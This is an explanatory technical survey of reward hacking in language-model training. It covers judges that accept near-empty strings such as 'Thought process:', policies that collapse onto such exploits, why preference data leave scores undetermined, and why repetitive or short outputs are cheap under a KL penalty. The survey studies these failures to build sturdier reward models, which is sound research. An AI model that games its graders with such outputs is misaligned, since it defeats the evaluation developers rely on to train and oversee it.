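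Huang and colleagues got very different results for the same family. Qwen2.5-72B was among the safest judges in their test, accepting only 0.4% of the empty symbols. But the general models in that test were not given the question, were instructed to reject nonsense, and reasoned before giving a verdict. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and an auditor who tests one prompt learns little about how the model would judge with another.

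### Generative and discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which is trained to give only a verdict. Both did far better than the generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning. Averaged over the 13 types of hand-built answer, the version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.1% and the 3-billion version 0.4%, while the fine-tuned generative verifier accepted 18.8%. Both versions of xVerify saw the question, so hiding it isn't the only way to make a judge resistant.

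The researchers also trained a policy with the larger version as the second check. At the reported checkpoints, the training reward never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7, slightly above the best of the earlier DeepScaleR runs. This is stronger evidence than a test on fixed answers, although it comes from a single run of 550 steps.

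There are two proposed explanations for why generative verifiers are fooled more easily than discriminative ones. A generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading response can steer that text. A discriminative verifier is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore surface features. No controlled test supports either explanation, and the ten-string experiment is evidence against the first. Its general-purpose judges had to reply with only yes or no, so there was no reasoning to steer, yet several still accepted most of the near-empty answers.

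Training for the verdict seems to matter more. Multi-sub RM, which its developers also fine-tuned to reply with only yes or no, averaged 1.1% on the ten strings. General-Verifier, which reasons before its verdict, averaged 9.7%, and Omni-Judge, which gives its verdict and then a justification, averaged 14.3%. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A generative verifier's weaknesses don't always ruin a training run. General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of the gibberish in the test by Huang and colleagues, yet policies trained with it as the second check got the best scores on both Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified.

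### Repairing a judge with first sentences

Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by training it on many opening sentences labeled as wrong. They took the 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM, picked 20,000 of the questions, and had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step. From each new answer they kept only the first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B", and labeled it NO. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on all 180,000 examples.

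The researchers kept the ten test strings out of the new examples. The repaired judges still rejected the strings almost every time, with average false-positive rates of 0.1% for the smaller model and 0.8% for the larger. They also rejected blank spaces and punctuation, which look nothing like a first sentence. The repair did not reduce ordinary accuracy, and the smaller judge's kappa with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

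Most of the repaired judge's improvement came with ordinary training on graded answers. Multi-sub RM began as the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from the same 160,000 examples, but without the 20,000 added sentences. The unmodified model averaged 12.6% on the ten strings, Multi-sub RM 1.1% and the repaired judge 0.1%. The prompt also changed between the unmodified model and Multi-sub RM. The added sentences mattered most in the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

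As Gupta and Joshi point out, the repaired judges have been tested only offline, so no policy was trained against them in the published tests. The collapsed run used Qwen2.5-72B, and Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating it with a repaired judge.

A fixed audit can miss a specific exploit until a policy finds it, even when the general danger is known. Other researchers had already shown in 2024 that nonsensical strings could win high scores from judges that compare two answers. But "Thought process:" was added to a test of verifiers only after a policy had collapsed onto it, and the 13 hand-built types were based on a policy's earlier use of "{" and gibberish. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that developers can forecast which pattern a policy will exploit first, but this requires a list of known patterns to choose from.

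In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested the repaired judge on strings they had found that were not on its makers' list. The judge accepted almost none of the original ten strings, but on 2% to 10% of prompts, depending on the benchmark, it accepted at least one of the new ones.

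## What do pairwise comparisons settle about responses unlike the training data?

Preference pairs determine only the differences in score between the responses they contain. The scores of all other responses depend on what the network learned in pretraining, its initial weights and how training changed them. A reward model trained on these pairs can therefore score a worthless response far above every good one, whereas a yes/no judge at worst gives an empty answer the same reward as a correct one.

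### Which scores the data determine

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps, so adding 100 points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that if r fits the data, so does r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt.

Pairwise comparisons leave a constant C(x) undetermined for each prompt, but this is harmless when training a policy. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's probabilities are normalized to total 1 for each prompt, which cancels C(x). GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean reward. The constant only causes trouble when a developer combines scores from several reward models, since each model may have a different one.

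Repeated comparisons can determine the size of the gap between two responses' scores. If raters prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point. Gaps also add up along a chain, so comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the gap between A and C. But if no chain of comparisons connects a response to the others, and the model scores each response separately, that response can have any score without changing the loss.

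Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) writes the loss for unlimited data as a sum over pairs, each weighted by how often it is compared, and shows that the true reward minimizes this sum. But pairs that are never compared have zero weight, so any other reward function that gives the same differences in reward on the remaining pairs minimizes it too. *Reward Bias Substitution* also notes that the problem doesn't depend on sample size.

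### Two rewards that fit equally well

In a small example, each response has a substance score s and contains k repeated fragments. Every response in the training pairs has k = 0. One reward model computes 2s, and another computes 2s + 0.5k.

| Response | s | k | Score under 2s | Score under 2s + 0.5k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ordinary answer | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Excellent ordinary answer | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
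| Forty repeated fragments | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

On the pair of ordinary answers, both models have a gap of 4 points and a loss of about 0.018. They also agree on every other pair in the training data and on every audit set whose responses all have k = 0, so no measure of accuracy or bias on such a set can distinguish them. But the second model scores the worthless response 14 points above the excellent one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that a rater would prefer the worthless response more than 99.999% of the time.

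Like the reward with c = 0.5, any reward 2s + ck fits the data, including those with a negative c, which score repetition below everything else. The repeated fragments outscore the excellent answer when 40c is more than 6, so a c just above 0.15 is enough. A single repeated fragment would then add only about 0.15 points, which raises a response's chance of winning an even comparison from 50% to 54%. An auditor who found an effect that small could easily dismiss it.

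Even adding repetitive responses to the training data may not determine c, the effect of repetition on the score. If both responses in a pair have k = 5, the term 5c appears in both scores and cancels. Only pairs whose responses differ in k provide information about c.

### What fills the gap

A real reward model has to give the repeated fragments some score. Its last layer, as in the standard design from the first section, computes w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response at the last token, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the loss never changes it.

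Suppose first that the developer trains only w and leaves the rest of the network fixed. Each step of gradient descent then adds to w a multiple of

h(chosen) − h(rejected)

for every pair. The update formula in Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, has this form. If the two responses never differ in some direction of h, no update ever has a component in that direction, and w keeps its initial value there. In the example, a weight on k that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at 0 ends at 0. The two rewards in the table could come from the same data and the same training method with different starting weights.

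Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would easily fix this problem by pulling the unused weight toward 0. It doesn't help when the same error comes from the pretrained representation. A network has no feature that measures substance alone. It might instead have a feature f that responds to on-topic words and equals s + 0.25k, because repeating an on-topic fragment adds on-topic words. When k = 0, f measures substance perfectly, so training gives it a weight of 2. The score is then 2f, or 2s + 0.5k. The data support the weight on f well, and the error comes entirely from how f behaves when k is large.

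Developers usually train the whole network, so h changes as well as w. The statement about frozen directions then no longer holds, and training on familiar responses can unpredictably change the scores of unfamiliar ones.

### Why margins keep growing

The linear head's output also has no upper limit, and the loss pushes toward larger scores. Doubling the gap in a pair from 3 points to 6 cuts the loss from about 0.05 to about 0.0025, and doubling it again cuts it to about 0.000006. The loss never reaches zero, so if a model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss.

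Data are called separable if some setting of the weights can rank them perfectly. Soudry and colleagues prove that when gradient descent trains a linear model on such data and nothing restrains the weights, the loss goes to zero while the length of w and the margin on every example grow without limit. The length grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles it. The direction of w settles on the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extend the result on direction to linear networks of any depth and to a large family of similar losses.

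A longer w magnifies all scores, including those of responses that nobody compared. If the weight on f in the example grows from 2 to 4, the excellent answer's score rises from 6 to 12 and that of the worthless repeated fragments from 20 to 40. The fragments' lead doubles from 14 to 28 points, although the model has learned nothing new about repetition.

Rater disagreement and early stopping limit this growth in practice. When raters split 73 to 27 on the same pair, a gap larger than 1 point makes the fit worse. Developers also stop training early. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, kept the version of each reward model that did best on validation data. But datasets often have only one label per pair, and a large network may be able to fit that label even when it is wrong.

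A trained network does have a highest score. Many language models rescale h to a roughly constant length before the last layer, so the score can't exceed the length of w times the length of h. But the comparison loss doesn't tie that maximum to the scores of good answers. If the developer trained the model to reproduce ratings from 0 to 1 and forced its output into that range, a strange response could at best tie with an excellent one. The model could still misjudge responses. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku network learned from valid and invalid grids, without any comparisons, and it approved most of the invalid grids with unfamiliar endings. Every learned scorer can make errors on responses unlike its training data, but training on comparisons can make those errors larger because it fixes neither the overall level of the scores nor their maximum.

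### Equal accuracy, different scores

A 2023 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google is the clearest test of whether this freedom matters in real networks. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Within a size, the five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models of each size.

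The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was no higher than that for any of the three sizes on either task with preference pairs. An auditor comparing accuracies would have had no reason to choose one model over another.

The researchers next used each model for best-of-n selection and had the other models score the summaries it picked. The table shows the average scores for the largest size.

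| Summaries sampled per post | Score from the model that picked | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Some gap between the first column of scores and the others is inevitable, because the highest of 64 noisy scores will tend to be too high. The difference between the last two columns is more informative because it depends only on whether the models shared a pretraining run. It therefore reflects something that the preference data left undetermined and that varied with the pretraining seed. The gap didn't disappear in larger models. When choosing from 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% of the time if they shared it.

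Models with equal accuracy can get different held-out pairs right, so some of this disagreement could exist on familiar responses too. But the researchers also compared the models' rankings during reinforcement learning, and agreement fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining.

The seed only partly determines how a reward model extrapolates. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the preferred responses and about 8% of the rejected ones were lists, so the data gave no obvious reason to favor lists. Yet three of five reward models with different pretraining produced policies that wrote about half their responses as lists. A policy trained on the average of all five scores did the same, which is one reason such ensembles are only a partial defense. The three reward models had extrapolated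 in the same direction, perhaps because their pretraining data came from the same source. Checking whether several models agree can therefore catch some extrapolation errors and miss others.

### Scoring every one-token response

Another way to study unfamiliar responses is to score all of them, which is possible if they are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench benchmark. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 responses for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

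The models' average scores varied widely. Two Skywork models had the same base model and size, and came second and third among the ten on the benchmark, yet one averaged −9.3 over the tokens and the other −30.4. This difference is harmless by itself, since only gaps between scores matter to the policy, but the rankings varied too. A model with 2 billion parameters ranked "LOVE" first, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The smaller model also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own.

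The smaller model ranked mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom of the list, and the larger one mostly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". But "homosexuals" was second from last in the larger model's entire vocabulary. Christian and colleagues think that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, and that the models therefore learned to give the words themselves low scores. This would be the same kind of extrapolation error as with the feature f, where a signal that was useful in the training data gives the wrong result elsewhere.

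The researchers found that benchmark position and base model together best explained which models ranked tokens alike. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the words were, this tendency was still statistically significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for a version of the prompt that asked for the "worst" thing. Preference data may favor common words for good reasons, so this tendency alone doesn't prove that the bias came from pretraining. Together with the influence of the base model, however, it suggests that pretraining affected the scores.

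Exhaustive scoring removes the problem of choosing an audit set, but only for one-token responses, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion responses of two tokens and 17 quadrillion of three. The scores of one-token responses also don't limit how high two-token responses can score. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the best single token scored 4.56 on the "greatest" prompt, but a search that swaps tokens to raise the score found responses of two or three tokens that scored 9.0 and 9.4. These were the words "LOVE" and "LIFE" with asterisks and punctuation. The answers were reasonable, but the formatting apparently added more points than the best choice of a single word could. Scoring single tokens also can't test responses that repeat fragments, such as one containing forty of them.

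### Coverage and pessimism

If the data leave some scores undetermined, a developer can assume the worst about them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can succeed where trusting the best-fitting reward fails. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, as if the developer trained only the last layer and the right weights existed. They consider a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated score.

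Their counterexample has four possible responses and two features, not counting a third feature that is 0 for every response. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

| Response | Features | True score | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | One with a₂ |
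| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

The best response is a₄, which no rater has seen. Responses a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them determine its weight precisely. Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about the first feature. Raters are noisy, and this one has a 27% chance of preferring a₂. If that happens, the best-fitting weight on the first feature is positive instead of −1, and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂, which is at least 1 point worse than a₄. The policy therefore loses at least 0.1 points on average however large n becomes, because the extra data never include a second comparison of a₂ with a₃.

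A pessimistic policy subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated score before choosing. The penalty is the product of two numbers. One is a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other measures coverage, meaning how well the differences between compared responses account for the features of the response in question. To define it, let d be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, and let Σ be the average of d·dᵀ over all pairs. The coefficient for a response with features φ is the length of the vector

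Σ^(−1/2) φ,

where a small constant is added to the diagonal of Σ if some direction has no data. A low coefficient means good coverage. For a single feature, it is the size of that feature in the response divided by its typical (root-mean-square) difference within a pair.

In the counterexample, the coefficient is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for a₁ and a₂, so as n grows, the penalty on a₄ shrinks to zero but the penalties on a₁ and a₂ do not. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a simulation of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy approached the best policy as the data grew, but the greedy policy did not.

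The general theorem bounds the pessimistic policy's loss by the margin of error times the coefficient of the best policy's average features, so the data need to cover only the best policy. The data can omit every kind of bad response, because the penalty keeps the pessimistic policy away from such responses. A greedy policy has no such penalty and can fail by choosing any uncovered response whose score happens to be too high.

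Coverage is different from support. The response a₄ lies outside the data's support but has excellent coverage, because the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ isolate the feature it has. In the example with repeated fragments, pairs in which both responses have k = 5 put repetition inside the support but provide no coverage of it. Pairs that differ in k may still provide too little coverage. Suppose 100 pairs have equal substance and differ by one fragment, and raters choose between them almost evenly. The standard error of c is then about 0.2. The score of a response with 40 fragments multiplies c by 40, so the uncertainty in that score is about 8 points, more than the entire score of the excellent answer.

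The theorem can guide reasoning about reward models, but it can't certify a real one. Its error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the allowed range of scores. If scores can run from −10 to 10, this factor multiplies the margin of error by about 22,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful for any realistic dataset. The theorem also requires fixed features. When Zhu and colleagues extend their estimate to nonlinear rewards, an error term remains even with unlimited data. Finally, the features have to be the right ones. If the representation contains only f = s + 0.25k, the ordinary pairs cover f well. The repeated fragments have f = 10, only a few times the values in the training data, so their penalty shrinks as n grows and the pessimistic policy would eventually choose them.

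### When pretrained features extrapolate well

Scores outside the support are still often sensible. Christian and colleagues found that positive words scored higher than negative ones when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, and lower when it asked for the worst. Preference data probably include few one-word answers, so the models had carried over something about meaning from longer responses. Meaningless code fragments scored low on both prompts, and random gibberish usually scores low too.

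Optimization can also benefit from this. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to evaluate the summaries that their 3-billion-parameter models picked from 64 samples. On average, the picks beat summaries from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. In the table above, even models with different pretraining scored the picks 1.68 points higher than an average summary, which is 76% of the gain that the picking model itself assigned. (The evaluator learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors.)

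The size of the reward model and the distance from familiar responses both affected the results. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on the same summaries, the evaluator's average score for policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter models kept rising, from 0.79 at a coefficient of 0.1 to 1.73 at 0.01. With the 220-million-parameter models, it fell from −0.40 to −1.78. A better representation apparently kept the reward model's scores useful farther from familiar responses, but this comparison doesn't show how much farther, or whether the larger models would have failed with an even weaker penalty.

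A learned score is most likely to be right about a new response when the response combines features that the training pairs have already separated, as a₄ does, and when the features that earned reward in training still go with quality. A clear explanation of an unfamiliar subject may meet both conditions, since clarity and correctness mean much the same there as elsewhere. A response that repeats one fragment forty times probably meets neither. A large pretrained network has seen plenty of repetitive text and can presumably distinguish it from an essay, but if no training pair contrasts the two, the preference data don't determine whether repetition should raise or lower the score.

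## Why does optimization find the responses that are scored wrongly?

A reward model can score many responses wrongly without doing harm, as long as the policy never writes them. Optimization raises the probability of any response that scores highly, whether because the response is good or because the reward model scores it too high.

### Selection on error

Suppose that each score is the sum of two parts:

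score = quality + error.

Suppose a reward model's score is the response's quality plus an error, and that across ordinary responses to a prompt the two are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is unbiased across these responses. But if a developer samples 16 of them and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages about 2.5, of which about 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

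Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent and normal, a response whose score is s points above the mean has an expected quality that is above the mean by

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This is positive whenever s is, so noise of this kind wastes part of the optimization but never makes the result worse.

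Correlated errors can make it worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. With a covariance C between quality and error, the fraction becomes

(Var(quality) + C) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2C).

The proof covers cases where quality varies more than error, which keeps the fraction positive. If error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter point for each extra point of score.

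A rare exploit does similar damage. The first example could also include an exploit that the policy writes once in 1,000 samples. Its quality is −3 and its error is +11, so it scores 8.

| Samples (n) | Chance that they include the exploit | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.59 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.97 | 1.32 |
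| 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.74 | −1.05 |

Auditing a few dozen samples would probably miss this exploit, and choosing the highest-scoring answer from a few dozen would still improve the answers. But choosing from 1,000 selects the exploit most of the time.

Gao and colleagues report an example in which a small reward model picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and a larger gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes errors too, and results for single questions are much noisier than averages.

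With language models, nobody knows the exact error in each score, so Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A policy proposed N short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted and scored the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. The researchers added known errors to the simulator's predictions, then rescored each chosen sequence without them. In a task with a frying pan, the errors were random noise in the predicted positions of objects. Raising N from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the correct reward for the same choices fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

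They highlighted that task because the effect was strong there. On average over all 60 tasks and three types of error, selecting with a flawed score was still better than not selecting. The robot finished safely 43.8% of the time with one sample and 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was correct.

### Which strange outputs are cheap?

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n selection, can make a rare response common unless a KL penalty makes that too expensive. The first section gave the formula for the best policy under this penalty. To see why it is the best, write the objective for a policy π on one prompt as

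Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all responses y. The formula defines the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

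As Khalaf and colleagues point out, computing π* exactly is hopeless for a language model, because Z sums over every possible response. But the formula can still compare an exploit with everything else. Assume that ordinary answers have nearly all of the reference policy's probability and that they all get the same score. If the exploit x scores Δ points higher, its odds against all ordinary answers together are

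π_ref(x) · e^(Δ/β).

A policy that always writes the exploit x has a KL divergence from the reference policy of −log π_ref(x), measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). The odds are even when β = Δ / (−log π_ref(x)). With a smaller β, the best policy mostly writes the exploit.

The table's score advantage of 26.3 points comes from an adversarial search described in a later section. The probabilities are assumed.

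| Output | Assumed probability under the reference policy | Cost in nats | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular random string of 2,048 tokens | 10⁻⁵ per token | 23,600 | 0.001 |
| A ten-token fragment, then 2,000 tokens of repeats | 10⁻⁵ per token, then 0.95 per token | 218 | 0.12 |
| A response of three tokens | 10⁻³ per token | 21 | 1.3 |

One published measurement, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), supports the figure for random strings. The researchers searched for a 133-token string that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. Llama 2 Chat, the reference policy, gave the string a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly one in 24,000 per token. The string scored only about 2.6 points above the average response, so its break-even β is 0.002.

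The figure for repeats is more of a guess. If the reference policy continued the loop with a probability of 0.8 per token instead of 0.95, the penalty would be 561 nats and the break-even β would be about 0.05. That is still more than 40 times the break-even β for the random string.

This penalty may explain why the exploits in earlier sections are so often short or repetitive. A short response has few tokens to penalize. Starting a loop incurs a large penalty, but each further repetition adds little, because language models tend to predict that a repeated phrase will repeat again. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.95, another copy of a ten-token fragment adds about 0.5 nats, which is a penalty of 0.05 points when β is 0.1. If each copy adds even 0.15 points to the score, the best policy repeats the fragment up to the length limit.

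Short or repetitive outputs are also easier to discover. Training can only reward what the policy samples, and a three-token answer with a probability of one in a billion becomes far more likely after a few updates that favor short answers. A loop can grow one repeat at a time if each repeat raises the score. Training has no such gradual path to a particular random string unless parts of it already score well.

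The calculation also shows that a small β does little against a yes/no judge. In the run that collapsed onto "Thought Process:", β was 0.01, so the reward for passing instead of failing could offset the penalty for 100 nats of divergence. A policy that always gives a two-word answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion times diverges by only 21 nats.

This calculation ignores differences in score among ordinary answers. The best policy also shifts toward the higher-scoring ones, which reduces the exploit's advantage and lowers the break-even β. The calculation also overstates the KL divergence needed to produce gibberish, because 23,600 nats is the divergence for writing one particular string every time. If almost any gibberish scores highly, the policy can write a different string each time, and the divergence depends on the total probability that the reference policy gives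 to all those strings. Once a text has turned into gibberish, a language model's predictions may become so spread out that continuing it adds little divergence.

With β at zero, the objective no longer penalizes improbable responses. The best policy then writes the highest-scoring response, however improbable it was, and a random string is as good as a loop with the same score. Only limited sampling, the length of the run and the algorithm's restrictions on each update hold the policy back. The policies that fooled a math verifier with long strings of random characters were trained without a KL penalty, which fits this account, although no one repeated those runs with one. A very small β isn't much better. The keyword experiment in the first section used 0.001, which is low enough for even the random string in the table to win.

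It is less clear how much a penalty helps in practice. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### The rise and fall of quality

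The same 2022 OpenAI paper gave the first careful measurements of overoptimization. The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized against them with best-of-n selection and with PPO. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

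With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The values of a and b differ between the methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. The researchers chose that formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

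Independent normal errors can't produce such a fall, because under such errors quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of b, to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

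These curves are a limited guide to strange outputs. They average over many prompts, so they don't show whether quality fell a little everywhere or collapsed on a few prompts. The best-of-n experiments also reached only about 10 nats, far too few to find a loop that requires 218.

Later researchers have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it at three model sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, for DPO and two related methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it again for best-of-n.

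Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, under best-of-n and similar methods, average quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. This can't be true for every relationship between score and quality. In the example with the rare exploit, average quality rises and then falls, but with billions of samples some ordinary response would outscore the exploit and average quality would rise again. The theorem holds if quality, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once. A developer who stops optimizing at the first peak in average quality is relying on this condition.

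The 2022 formulas left open how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a plain square root and 57.1% for a straight line. (The logarithm alone did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

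They conclude from their theory that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would then only about double the allowed divergence. However, they selected from or reweighted at most 8,192 samples per prompt and didn't train any policies. Their theory also assumes an ideal reward model that gives an average score to any response the data gives no information about, so the model has no exploits of the kind that extrapolation creates.

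### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result with a flawed reward model depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal and exponential distributions.

Their main construction takes the responses that score above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, while leaving the rest of the policy's behavior almost unchanged. This adds at least about c points to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

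(c/t) · log((c/t) / p),

where p is the chance that the starting policy scores above t. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, p = 1/t³, and a light one, p = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence with the heavy tail | KL divergence with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
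| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points with almost no divergence by producing responses with ever more extreme scores ever more rarely. The same works for any c, so the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. No choice of β prevents this. If quality itself is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the one it started from, because it writes ordinary responses nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

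If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as β shrinks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the damage from optimizing a flawed measure depends on the tail of its error.

The good result requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model is unbiased. Its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for high scores can't push average quality above 1. In language models, errors and quality are unlikely to be independent. For example,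 reward models overrate repeated fragments, which are worthless.

Heavy tails can also be more harmful when the error depends on the response's quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly on bad responses. As the score rises, quality falls to its minimum, whereas in the heavy-tailed theorem it only returns to its starting level. In this construction, quality falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

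### Measurements on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, Starling and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the generated text. Starling's scores on random tokens included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers conclude that the scores and the errors in them are probably light-tailed in the cases that matter for training.

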